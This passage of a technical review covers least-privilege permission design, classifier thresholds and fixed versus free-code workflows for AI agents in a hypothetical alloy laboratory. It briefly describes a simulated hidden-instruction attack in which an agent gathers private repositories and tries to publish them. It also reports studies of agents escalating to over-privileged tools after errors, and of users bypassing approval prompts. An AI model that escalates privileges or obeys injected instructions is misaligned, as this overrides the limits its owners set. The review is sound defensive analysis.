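The alloy permission list stays the same for the whole run. This makes it easy to audit and prevents a hidden instruction from getting the agent more permissions. A fixed list suits work whose needs are clear from the plan. In exploratory work, the agent may discover halfway through that it needs another dataset. The run then has to stop, unless the user granted overly broad permissions at the start to avoid this.

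Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" as an alternative. The agent starts with a small baseline and may request more within an outer boundary that its owner has set. Each addition is a lease that ends automatically, and it draws on a budget that refills over time. Some combinations are forbidden at any price. For each minute, the agent pays

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), with s = 1 / (1 − φ).

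Each w measures how powerful one extra permission is. In the paper's example, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains, so the penalty rises as the agent gets closer to completing that combination.

Suppose the alloy agent's baseline is the untrusted literature compilation, and it also requests read access to the creep tests. The session would then contain two of the three forbidden properties, so φ is 2/3 and s is 3. Reading uses 3 × 1 = 3 units of budget a minute, or 180 units over a full one-hour lease. If the agent then requests a file upload, the software refuses, however much budget remains. Sub-agents share their parent's budget and history, so the agent can't get around the refusal by delegating the upload to a new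 sub-agent.

The agent sees these prices before it chooses an action, which should encourage it to ask for less. In one simulated task, an agent that read some code first and requested write access only when it had a fix spent 93 units. Requesting both read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. But Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it with real models. An agent might ignore the prices, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished.

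In their simulated attack, a hidden instruction made the agent collect private repositories and try to publish them. The budget limited it to eight repositories, held for between 11 and 18 minutes each, but it was the ban on the forbidden combination that stopped publication. A leak can take seconds, so a laboratory should ban outright any action it cannot undo and use the budget for the rest.

Surapani and colleagues would vary the procedure with the risk. An agent could do low-risk reading with a narrow credential, but the server that holds the resource would check riskier operations, and a person would have to approve deleting data or sending it outside. For example, the alloy agent could get access to another public dataset automatically, while the server could run a check before the agent reads the tensile tests, and the agent could ask the user before any file leaves the laboratory.

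## Choosing how strict the permissions should be

A permission list can over-grant, giving a task access it doesn't need, or under-grant, withholding access it does need. Tightening the list usually reduces over-grants but adds under-grants, so a laboratory has to decide how many blocked tasks it will accept in return for less unused access.

### Measuring both errors

Suppose a laboratory has five permissions and weights each by the harm its misuse could do: reading the literature compilation (1), reading the creep tests (2), writing to a results folder (2), overwriting the shared dataset (3) and uploading files to outsiders (3), for a total of 11. A task's severity-weighted exposure is the sum of the weights of the permissions it receives. The exposure removed is the weight of the permissions it does not receive, as a share of the total. The alloy task needs only to read the creep tests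 and write to the results folder.

| Access granted | Exposure | Exposure removed | Can the task finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five permissions | 11 | 0% | Yes |
| Creep tests, results folder | 4 | 64% | Yes |
| Creep tests, shared dataset | 5 | 55% | No |
| Creep tests | 2 | 82% | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | No |

The third row has one error of each kind. The last two rows score better than the correct list in the second row because every withheld permission counts as a gain, even one the task needed. Granting no permissions removes 100% of the exposure, but the agent then can't complete any task that needs a tool. The percentage of exposure removed is therefore uninformative without the share of tasks that lost a permission they needed.

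The weights are also a matter of judgement, and percentages based on different weights are not comparable. In the elastic scheme described earlier, administering a resource counts nine times as much as reading it, while here the heaviest permission counts three times as much as the lightest.

### A trial on 600 office tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured both errors for a system that combines three limits described earlier: a role ceiling for each department, a classifier that reads the task description, and rules against dangerous combinations.

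The tasks come from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). A language model wrote 600 requests from staff in six departments of a fictional software company, without seeing the list of permissions. In a second pass, a model labelled each request with only the permissions it needed, from a list of 15 that included reading a database, making a web request and sending external email. A human review of 60 requests closely matched the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

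The role ceilings fit these tasks unusually well because Noyan revised the policy and the dataset together. The revisions cut the number of requests that needed a permission their department did not have from 46 to three. A laboratory that does not test and revise its roles in this way should expect its ceilings to block more work.

Each of the 15 permissions has a weight of 3, 2 or 1, and the weights add up to 31. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

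| Limits applied | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 15 permissions) | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and combination rules | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the role ceiling to the classifier reduced exposure by another 0.2 points. The entire reduction came from two tasks in which the ceiling mistakenly withheld a permission that the classifier had correctly granted.

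The 84.4% is close to the most that any correct system could have removed. The classifier alone granted permissions with an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 was unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed an average weight of at least 4.36 out of 31, so a correct system could have removed at most about 86%.

Comparing the system with granting all 15 permissions overstates its benefit, since many organisations already restrict access by role. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceilings. That is still a large reduction, but more than a fifth of the tasks had permissions denied.

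### Two classifiers and six thresholds

The classifier gives each permission a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if the confidence reaches a threshold. Noyan tried two flat thresholds and four sets with higher thresholds for riskier permissions. For example, "0.8/0.6/0.4" means a threshold of 0.8 for the riskiest group, 0.6 for the middle one and 0.4 for the safest.

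The main comparison was between RoBERTa-large and Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa-large is a small language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan fine-tuned in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a much larger commercial model, which received the list of permissions and six worked examples in its prompt. In the table, "blocked" is the percentage of tasks denied something they needed, "excess" is the average weight of unnecessary permissions per task, and "precision" is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions.

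| Thresholds | RoBERTa blocked | RoBERTa excess | RoBERTa precision | Haiku blocked | Haiku excess | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.42 | 0.941 | 22% | 0.67 | 0.895 |
| 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 0.915 | 14% | 0.91 | 0.865 |
| 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 21% | 0.63 | 0.897 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.65 | 0.898 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.848 |
| 0.6/0.4/0.2 | 18% | 0.72 | 0.885 | 11% | 1.26 | 0.816 |
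| 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.832 | 10% | 2.88 | 0.697 |

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use that the system must block fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both targets. RoBERTa was precise enough at two settings but blocked 21% and 27% of tasks. Haiku's loosest setting missed the blocking target by one task, but its precision dropped to 0.697.

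The first target is hard to meet partly because a task fails if it lacks any permission it needs. If a classifier grants each needed permission 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will grant every permission needed for 81% of the tasks that need two and 73% of those that need three.

The better classifier depends on how harmful a blocked task is compared with unnecessary permissions. At 0.8/0.6/0.4, Haiku blocked seven fewer tasks per hundred than RoBERTa but granted 38 more units of unnecessary weight. Haiku is the better choice only if blocking one task is worse than granting about 5.4 units of unnecessary weight (38 / 7). These rates are imprecise because there were only 100 test tasks. The 95% interval around RoBERTa's 21%, for example, runs from about 14% to 30%.

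Changing the permissions helped more than changing the thresholds. When Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of permitted cases, RoBERTa's precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of blocked tasks fell from 21% to 18%. Database access was the largest remaining problem and accounted for 34% of the unnecessary weight, because a single permission covered both harmless and confidential tables. An alloy laboratory can avoid this by giving each dataset its own permission.

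### Combination rules with and without the classifier

Noyan wrote three rules. The first took away web requests from agents that could read a database, and the second took away external email from those agents. Both had exceptions for departments whose normal work needed the combination. The third took away web requests from agents that could read uploaded files.

When applied after the RoBERTa classifier, the rules removed nothing at any threshold, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. The classifier was therefore precise on ordinary requests. Every test request was legitimate, though, so the rules might still remove forbidden pairs during an attack.

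Without the exceptions, the first two rules acted on seven of the 100 tasks and removed a correctly granted permission in six of them. The share of blocked tasks rose from 23% to 28%.

Noyan then applied the rules directly to the role ceilings, as would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier. The rules reduced exposure in three departments but blocked legitimate tasks in all three.

| Department | Exposure removed from the role ceiling | Legitimate tasks blocked |
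|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Data and analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |

A role ceiling covers every task in the role, so it can include both permissions in a forbidden pair even when no single task uses both. Because every department could read uploaded files, the third rule removed web access from the whole data and analytics department. This blocked 28 tasks that needed the web but no uploaded file. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks did not use both permissions in the pair that blocked them.

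The same would happen to an alloy modeller role that included both access to private creep tests and permission to upload data outside. A rule applied to the whole role would stop an agent from publishing a cleaned copy of the public literature data, even if it never opened the creep tests. Noyan recommends applying such rules during the run, when an agent that has used one permission in a pair tries to use the other, but did not test this. Agent-C, described earlier, works at that point.

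The study usefully demonstrates the trade-off, but its percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a laboratory. One author designed the system, wrote the combination rules and ran the evaluation. The data are synthetic, the training and test tasks come from the same six departments, and no task is scientific. No agent carried out any of the tasks. Noyan inferred that a task was blocked from a missing permission in the labels, but a real agent might have found another way to finish or asked the user.

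### Asking the user for more

If the software can ask the user for a missing permission, granting the agent too few permissions leads to an interruption instead of a failed task. Asking the user protects the laboratory only if the user reads the request.

The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent. The post gives no sample size, time period or method. It attributes the rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests, but the rate alone can't show that fatigue is the cause.

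Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. However, the testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support making automatic checks the default.

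According to the same post, users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections were probably about the approach rather than safety. Still, the gap suggests that users examine a whole plan more closely than one command, which supports the single approval suggested earlier for the alloy run.

People also turn off permission requests when they come too often. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. If a laboratory sets its permissions too tightly, its researchers may work around them.

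If a classifier replaces the user, someone again has to choose how strict it should be. In its first post, Anthropic described a two-stage check. The fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviewed the actions the first had blocked, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The harmless actions were 10,000 real tool calls by employees, but the dangerous set had only 52 actions, so the 17% is a rough estimate.

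### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

Parkinson and colleagues cite evidence that agents often use permissions they don't need, which makes excess permissions riskier. The evidence comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, in which Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. They built 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary access, and three have more than the task needs, such as an administrator's override.

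The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. The 30% therefore includes agents that began with an ordinary tool and switched to a powerful one after an error. GPT-5.2 did this in 48 scenarios and chose a powerful tool first in five. The over-privileged rate ranged from 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B to under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

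*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Most of the larger models' rates were close to the originals, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9% instead of 55.9%, so the exact figures depend on the setup. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when no tool failed, compared with 70.4% when tools did fail. The researchers did not run the version without failures on the five larger models.

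They also found that the original measure misses many cases. Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%, usually after each ordinary tool had failed once, though retrying any of them would have worked.

Labelling each tool with its level of access reduced early escalation, but most models still escalated later. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it usually stopped after three errors and, without the labels or the instruction, completed only 19.9% of scenarios.

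These results mean that excess permissions are riskier than they first appear, even without an attacker. If the results folder is briefly unavailable and the alloy agent can also overwrite the shared dataset, it may save its output to the dataset instead. Both studies used simulated tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so a laboratory should measure this behaviour in its own agent.

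### A threshold for 100 alloy tasks

Suppose a classifier decides which of 100 alloy tasks may write to the shared dataset, and 35 of them need to. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Blocking a task that needs access delays it by 20 minutes while a researcher grants access and restarts the run. One unnecessary write permission in 60 leads to damage. If repairs take 30 hours, each unnecessary permission adds an average of 30 hours / 60, or 30 minutes, of repair work. With good backups, repairs take five hours and the average falls to 5 minutes. If the laboratory has to repeat measurements, repairs take 80 hours and the average rises to 80 minutes.

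The last three columns show the total cost in minutes for each of these cases.

| Threshold | Tasks blocked | Unnecessary write permissions | At 5 minutes each | At 30 minutes each | At 80 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always grant | 0 | 65 | 325 | 1,950 | 5,200 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 17 | **125** | 550 | 1,400 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 10 | 150 | 400 | 900 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 225 | **350** | 600 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 2 | 350 | 400 | **500** |
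| Never grant | 35 | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The threshold that loses the least time overall rises from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.8 as the time lost to damage increases. At 80 minutes, the two loosest thresholds lose more time than refusing every request, so a classifier with a badly chosen threshold can be worse than no classifier.

A short formula gives the same answers. Let p be the probability that a task needs the permission, B the cost of a blocked task and W the cost of an unnecessary permission. Denying access costs pB on average and granting it costs (1 − p)W, so the system should grant access when

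p > W / (W + B).

With B at 20 minutes and W at 30, the threshold is 30 / 50 = 0.6. If a blocked task instead wasted a furnace booking and lost two hours, the threshold would fall to 30 / 150 = 0.2. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to W, which a laboratory can often judge better than either value.

The formula requires a calibrated classifier, meaning that about 60% of the tasks it scores at 0.6 need the permission. The laboratory can check this against past tasks. It should also count how often researchers approve requests after a denial. If they approve nearly all of them without reviewing them, a strict threshold takes up their time and prevents little damage.

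The role ceiling should exclude write access to raw measurements that have no second copy, because average harm is a poor guide when the damage can't be repaired.

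## Deciding how much to fix, and handling work no template covers

Permissions determine what an agent can access, but a laboratory also has to decide how much of the scientific method to fix before the agent starts. Fixing more makes runs easier to repeat but creates more coverage gaps, which are legitimate requests that no template or registered tool can cover.

The alloy laboratory's own data could call for an analysis that no template covers. Some creep tests end before the specimen breaks, perhaps because another project needs the furnace. If a test stops at 5,000 hours with the specimen unbroken, the alloy's creep life is longer than 5,000 hours by an unknown amount. The registered training tool accepts only exact lives. An agent that has to use this tool can leave out the unfinished tests or enter 5,000 hours as the life, and either choice tends to make the most durable alloys look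 worse than they are. Statisticians have standard methods for such data, but the laboratory has not registered one.

### From free code to a fixed workflow

| Design | What the model decides | What happens to the unfinished tests |
|---|---|---|
| Free code | The whole program | The agent can write a method for them, rightly or wrongly |
| Approved tools | Which tools to call, in what order, with what arguments | The agent drops them, treats them as exact or reports the gap |
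| Fixed workflow | The answers to a few bounded questions | The workflow does whatever its author chose |

In a fixed workflow, a person writes the procedure as an ordinary program, which calls the model only where a step needs judgement. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Alibaba. When a Java program runs out of memory, for example, code collects the measurements and chooses the next step by comparing memory use with a threshold. The model only interprets the evidence and suggests a remedy. In the alloy workflow, code would load the data, train the predictor and run the search. The model might match the user's phrase "strength when hot" to a column and summarise the candidates.

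Qiu and colleagues tested their system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests. Each plan must follow practical rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and meet the user's requirements, such as a budget. The table compares their system with ATLAS, a multi-agent system that relies on prompts to enforce rules, and with ReAct, an ordinary agent loop. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

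| Result | Fixed workflow | ATLAS | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that met every rule and requirement | 35.56% | 18.00% | 10.40% |
| Practical rules broken | 11 | 275 | 835 |
| User requirements broken | 336 | 265 | Not given |

The fixed workflow almost never broke the practical rules, which Qiu and colleagues had written into code, but it broke more of the users' requirements than ATLAS did. They explain that they had concentrated on the practical rules, and they expect extra checks to close the gap.

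The first row needs some caution because Qiu and colleagues may have scored their system on different requests from those used for ATLAS. The paper describes three runs of 1,000 requests, but no whole number of successes in 3,000 attempts rounds to 35.56%. A score of 64 out of 180 does, and the benchmark's smaller validation set has 180 requests.

They also tested whether their system outperformed the others only because its programmers had given it more rules. They added the same rules to the prompts of three other agents and ran 100 requests. The fixed workflow scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5, CodeAct (an agent that acts by writing Python) 19.0 and ReAct 17.0. It is unclear what these scores measure, because the stated formula gives about 71 for the fixed workflow and 62 for ReAct when applied to the main results. If one formula produced all four scores, their order still suggests that a rule works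 better in code than in a prompt.

The fixed workflow's advantage was smaller on other tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it passed 40% of the trip-planning requests it was tested on, and ATLAS passed 35%. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, the fixed workflow completed 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct completed 13. Both failed at tasks such as growing plants and working out patterns of inheritance, where the right procedure depends on what the agent discovers. Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems.

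A well-specified process helps less if the model still chooses each call. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a templated system that turns business process diagrams into agents, and compares them with agents written by two general coding assistants, Cline and Roo. The templated system's agents made exactly the prescribed tool calls in 57.7% of runs, compared with 48.6% for Cline's and 38.1% for Roo's.

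Even the best agents departed from the diagram in about four in ten runs. All ten processes were deterministic, and Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed program could have run them. They chose agents because real users change their minds and supply corrections. If a laboratory expects no such changes, it should put the order of the steps in code.

### What industrial researchers asked for

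Strickland and colleagues looked for this trade-off in their interviews with 18 industrial experts, most of which lasted about 30 minutes. They used software to search 2,468 transcript passages for words associated with 17 themes. The themes they grouped under determinism averaged 88 mentions each, and those under flexibility averaged 75.

These averages don't show whether determinism or flexibility mattered more. The determinism group includes 191 mentions of connecting to other systems, such as laboratory databases, and these are not obviously requests for repeatable results. Without that theme, the group's average falls to 67, below the average for flexibility. The interviewees were also a convenience sample.

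One chemistry team distinguished "playing with a chatbot" from work that the organisation would rely on. A materials-science interviewee estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known components with small variations. A registry suits that work if users can easily swap one step or ingredient for another.

Strickland and colleagues also had 20 systems rated from 1 to 5 on determinism and conversational flexibility. A high determinism score requires strong checks before execution and a replayable record. A high flexibility score means ordinary language directly controls what the system does. The table gives median ratings for six of them.

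| System | Determinism | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT-style autonomous agents | 2 | 5 |
| LangChain, a framework for building agents | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI Assistants with tool calling | 4 | 4 |
| Dataiku, a data-analysis platform | 4 | 3 |
| Galaxy, a scientific workflow system | 5 | 2 |
| Snakemake, a scientific workflow system | 5 | 1 |

No system came top on both scales. Only OpenAI Assistants and Microsoft's Copilot Studio averaged at least 3.5 on each.

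Three language models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated every system five times from public documentation, and the authors then confirmed the median scores. Agreement was 0.80 for determinism and 0.98 for flexibility, where 1 is perfect. High agreement means that the models applied the instructions similarly, but their ratings could still be wrong. The models also differed on some well-known systems. Claude's median determinism score for Nextflow, another scientific workflow system, was 5, while the other two models gave it 3.

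Strickland and colleagues call the trade-off "partly structural", because systems that let conversation directly control execution tend to skip checks by design. The scales add to the trade-off because a system could hardly earn the top score on both. The top flexibility score requires minimal constraint on what the agent does, while the top determinism score requires an explicit workflow that software checks in advance. Their proposed solution is the schema gate described earlier, but they have not measured how often its users would run into coverage gaps.

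### The case for free code

New research often needs an operation that nobody has registered. *ASTER* (2026), which describes an agent for exoplanet research, presents the argument that code is a near-universal interface to computation. A capable agent with a terminal can in principle write whatever function it lacks, so developers don't have to predict every request. For scientific plots, for example, a tool with a parameter for every choice of style and content would be cumbersome.

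Code also makes it easier to combine operations. The alloy agent can write one loop to compare a predictor's errors across ten alloy families. An agent limited to individual tool calls may need ten calls and must then pass the results through its context. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites the original CodeAct experiments, in which agents that wrote code outperformed agents that wrote JSON calls on tasks with several tools. The gains were largest on tasks that required parallel or combined operations.

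Agents free to choose their own methods use some that a fixed list would miss. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which agents analysed the same dataset to test the same hypothesis. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the analyses fell outside the researchers' fixed list of analytic choices. A registry built from that list would have blocked or changed many of the analyses, although the count doesn't show that the unlisted choices were better.

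Direct comparisons offer limited support for this argument. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang (2026) tested two commercial coding agents with a full set of tools, only a command shell, or only a tool that runs code. Success rates did not differ significantly. In three of four combinations of agent and task type, the code-only version cost less than the cheaper of the other two versions, or about the same. But a shell can also run any program, so the experiment does not show what an agent loses when limited to approved operations. The tasks were also general computing and software repair rather than scientific work.

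*Rules to Tools* (2026) is closer to scientific work. Its agents repaired programs from SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, guided by either written rules or executable checks. On eight problems, each attempted twice with each kind of guidance, they succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with the checks and 13 of 16 with the rules. One problem accounts for the whole difference, and the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 12.5 percentage points in favour of the rules to 43.75 in favour of the checks. On seven further problems, they succeeded in 14 of 14 attempts with the checks and 13 of 14 with the rules. This is weak evidence that checks help, but the setup illustrates an option between free code and a registry, in which the agent writes its own program and fixed software tests it.

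### The reply from reproducibility and review

People who favour fixed methods object that the method can vary when an agent writes its own code. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that generated analyses could differ even between runs with the same settings. The study covered one task on one dataset, and the models had a single attempt with no chance to see errors and revise. Agents that can run and correct their code might produce more consistent analyses.

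Reviewing each analysis separately does not remove the variation. According to *ForkSCOPE*, 86% of the reports in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues passed an independent AI review. Their conclusions still varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies. For example, one alloy analysis could exclude tests above 900 °C while another kept them. Both could be defensible and still recommend different candidates.

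This creates an opening for selective reporting. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that when defensible analyses are easy to produce, a researcher can generate many and publish the most convenient. It adds that agents can also help by running a wide range of analyses and reporting all the results. The alloy team could see which of its 50 candidates stay near the top under 20 reasonable ways of cleaning the data. A fixed workflow would return the same list every time without showing that another reasonable method would change it.

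Free-form code also takes longer to review. A colleague can read a four-slot call in seconds but may miss a wrong split between training and test records in a 200-line script, and the next run may produce a different script. With a registry, the laboratory can review the code once and then check only the values that change.

### What a registry costs

Besides that single review, somebody has to write the function and its schema, test both, publish new versions and eventually retire the old ones. Strickland and colleagues propose an architecture in which a tool enters the registry only after automated checks of its parameters, documentation and availability. These checks do not show that the method is sound, so the alloy team should also run each new version on a small dataset with a known answer.

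When train_predictor 2.2 comes out, the team can't simply delete version 2.1, because a colleague repeating an old study still needs it. The registry can keep the old version for repeats and refuse it for new studies. If the team finds a serious fault in 2.1, they can use the stored plans to find every study that used that version.

Mature fields can share this work among many laboratories. *From Prompt to Pipeline* (Alam and Roy, 2025) reports that Galaxy's public collection holds more than 10,600 tools and that Nextflow has more than 1,550 modules. A small alloy group has to maintain its specialised tools itself. Strickland and colleagues expect coverage to be worst in frontier research, where flexibility matters most.

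A rough calculation can help a team decide whether to register a method. Suppose a tool for unfinished creep tests takes 16 hours to write and test, plus four hours of upkeep in the first year. If each use saves one hour of writing and reviewing a script, the team recovers those 20 hours after 20 uses that year. If a new script also has a 5% chance of an error that wastes 20 hours, and the registered tool avoids that error, each use saves another hour on average, so the team needs only ten uses.

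Three of Qiu and colleagues' fixed workflows took between 87 and 332 lines of code. Of the 53 workflows they tracked, more than 90% passed their checks and got a reviewer's approval within five rounds of dialogue between a person and an agent. Some of the rest contained business rules that contradicted each other. The workflows were company procedures with known steps, so a research method that scientists still dispute would probably take longer.

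A registry can also bias research towards questions that its tools can answer. If a registered tool returns an answer in minutes and building a new one takes a week, users will tend to reword their requests to fit the registered tool. A study of all the creep tests then becomes a study of only the finished ones, perhaps without anyone deciding to narrow it. The laboratory can check for this by logging each request that the registered tools could not handle, in the user's own words, along with the request that replaced it. Repeated substitutions would show which tool to add next.

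### Four responses to a coverage gap

The times below are rough guesses for the unfinished creep tests.

| Response | Time to a first result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | None | The user changes the question or works outside the system |
| Ask a person to write the workflow | Days | Requests pile up behind a few specialists |
| Let the model draft it for review | Hours | The reviewer misses a plausible error |
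| Allow free code in a confined environment | Minutes | An unchecked result enters the scientific record |

A refusal should name the missing operation. A user who reads "The training tool cannot use tests that ended before failure" knows what to ask for, while a general error message makes a workaround more likely. Refusing is right when the missing operation could cause damage, such as running a heating program outside the furnace's approved range.

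A person who understands the method can write a workflow without relying on the model's judgement. This is worth the delay when many later studies will depend on the workflow. They still need to test it, since expert code can contain errors too.

Letting the model draft the workflow could shorten that delay. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* summarises two studies as evidence that models produce plausibly structured workflows that still need correction. Both studies differ from that summary in ways that affect how strongly they support this claim.

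The first is from *Do Large Language Models Speak Scientific Workflows?* (Yildiz and Peterka, 2024). The summary reports that examples raised configuration accuracy from roughly 30% to 80%, but the paper measured how closely the generated text resembled a reference file, not whether the workflow ran. Adding one example file to the prompt raised the four models' average similarity scores from 34–45 to 84–92 out of 100. Of the five workflow systems the summary lists, only Parsl appears in the paper.

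A similarity score can miss the error that matters, because a file could match nearly all of the reference text and still fail over one wrong name. Without an example, OpenAI's o3 wrote "inputs" and "outputs" where the Wilkins workflow system requires "inports" and "outports". In a separate task, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both called functions that do not exist in the Henson system. When given an example, o3 wrote a correct Wilkins file, so a drafting agent should always see an existing registry entry.

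According to the summary of the second study, by Alam and Roy, GPT-4o reached 93% structural accuracy on Galaxy workflows after seeing examples, but no workflow ran without manual correction. Alam and Roy describe a different procedure, in which they first gave the model a plain instruction, then asked it to act as an expert, and finally asked it to reason step by step. They also name Gemini 2.5 Flash, not GPT-4o, as the most accurate model on Galaxy. The summary's figures are therefore unsafe to rely on.

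Alam and Roy moved to the next prompt only when a draft was incomplete or incorrect, and they judged the drafts against workflows curated by the research community. A laboratory doing work that no template covers usually has no such reference. For the unfinished creep tests, it can create one from finished tests with known lives by hiding the data after an earlier cut-off. A sound method should estimate the hidden lives more accurately than one that drops the shortened tests. This comparison gives the reviewer evidence about the method as well as the code.

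The system in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* leaves less for the model to draft. The model turns a genetics question into a structured request that names populations, chromosomes and regions, and tested code builds the workflow from it. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in every field correctly for 44.0% of 150 questions without reference documents and 83.3% with them. This design accommodates new vocabulary more easily than new methods, because an expert can add a population by editing a table in one of the reference documents, while a new scientific domain needs its own documents and workflow generator.

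Letting the agent write its own code without a template gives the quickest answer. The alloy agent could work in a temporary container that holds a copy of the creep tests, has no network connection and writes to a folder marked "exploratory". The laboratory would bar those results from publications and furnace orders until a reviewed workflow had reproduced them. Strickland and colleagues leave open whether such an exploratory mode can coexist with the guarantees of a schema gate. Strictly separating exploratory results from validated ones would at least keep an exploratory run from being mistaken for a validated one.

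The container protects the original files but does not check whether the analysis is scientifically sound. To add that check, the team can confine the agent's free-form code to one step of a fixed workflow, a combination Qiu and colleagues also suggest. Fixed code sets aside the test records, gives the agent's script only the training records, and scores the model it returns. The script can use any method for the unfinished tests, but it cannot leak test records into training because it never receives them.

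These responses also work in sequence. The agent explores the method in a container, a person reviews and tests the script, and the team registers it as a tool if others need it. *ASTER* gives a practical reason for registering it, since a tool can make a recurring task more reliable when agents keep struggling with it.

### Criteria for choosing

A laboratory can choose a design for each task based on how often the task recurs, whether its effects can be undone, how serious an error would be, and how new the method is.

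| Alloy task | Repetition | Reversible | Cost of an error | Novelty | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot a new dataset | Once | Yes | Minutes | High | Confined free code |
| Compare two validation methods | Occasional | Yes | Hours | Low | Approved tools |
| Retrain the predictor each month | Frequent | Yes | Days | Low | Fixed workflow |
| Model the unfinished creep tests | Once at first, then frequent | Yes | Days | High | Confined draft, review, then registration |
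| Melt a candidate alloy | Frequent | No | Weeks | Varies | Fixed workflow with human approval |

Fixed designs are more worthwhile for repeated work because the effort of building them is spread over many uses. In Borman and colleagues' comparison, the templated system used about 55,000 tokens to produce one working agent, while the two general assistants each used more than a million. Those figures exclude the human effort of designing the template, which Borman and colleagues consider hard to justify for demonstrations and other short-lived work.

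The harm an error would do can justify a fixed check even for a rare task. One of Qiu and colleagues' workflows blocks memory snapshots of servers that are still handling users' requests, because a snapshot briefly halts the program. Before they added that check, about six snapshots a quarter were taken from servers in use, and afterwards none were. These figures come from the company's own operations, not a controlled experiment, but the rule was simple and a program could test it before acting.

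A task's novelty is a reason to let the agent write free-form code only if mistakes would do little harm and could be undone. If a new task is irreversible, the laboratory should divide it. For example, the agent can write free-form code to design an unusual heat treatment, but the furnace should accept only programs that a person has approved and whose temperatures and heating rates fall within fixed limits.

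## Testing a constrained scientific agent

Three published scientific agents combine several of these limits. Their evaluations show that constrained agents can do useful work, but not how much the constraints contribute to it. To find out, a laboratory has to test its own agent with each limit on and off.

### Mozi: roles and fixed stages in drug discovery

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that limits the model in several places. A router, itself a prompted language model, first sends knowledge questions to a lookup step, single tasks to one worker agent, and full drug-discovery projects to a supervisor agent that plans the work.

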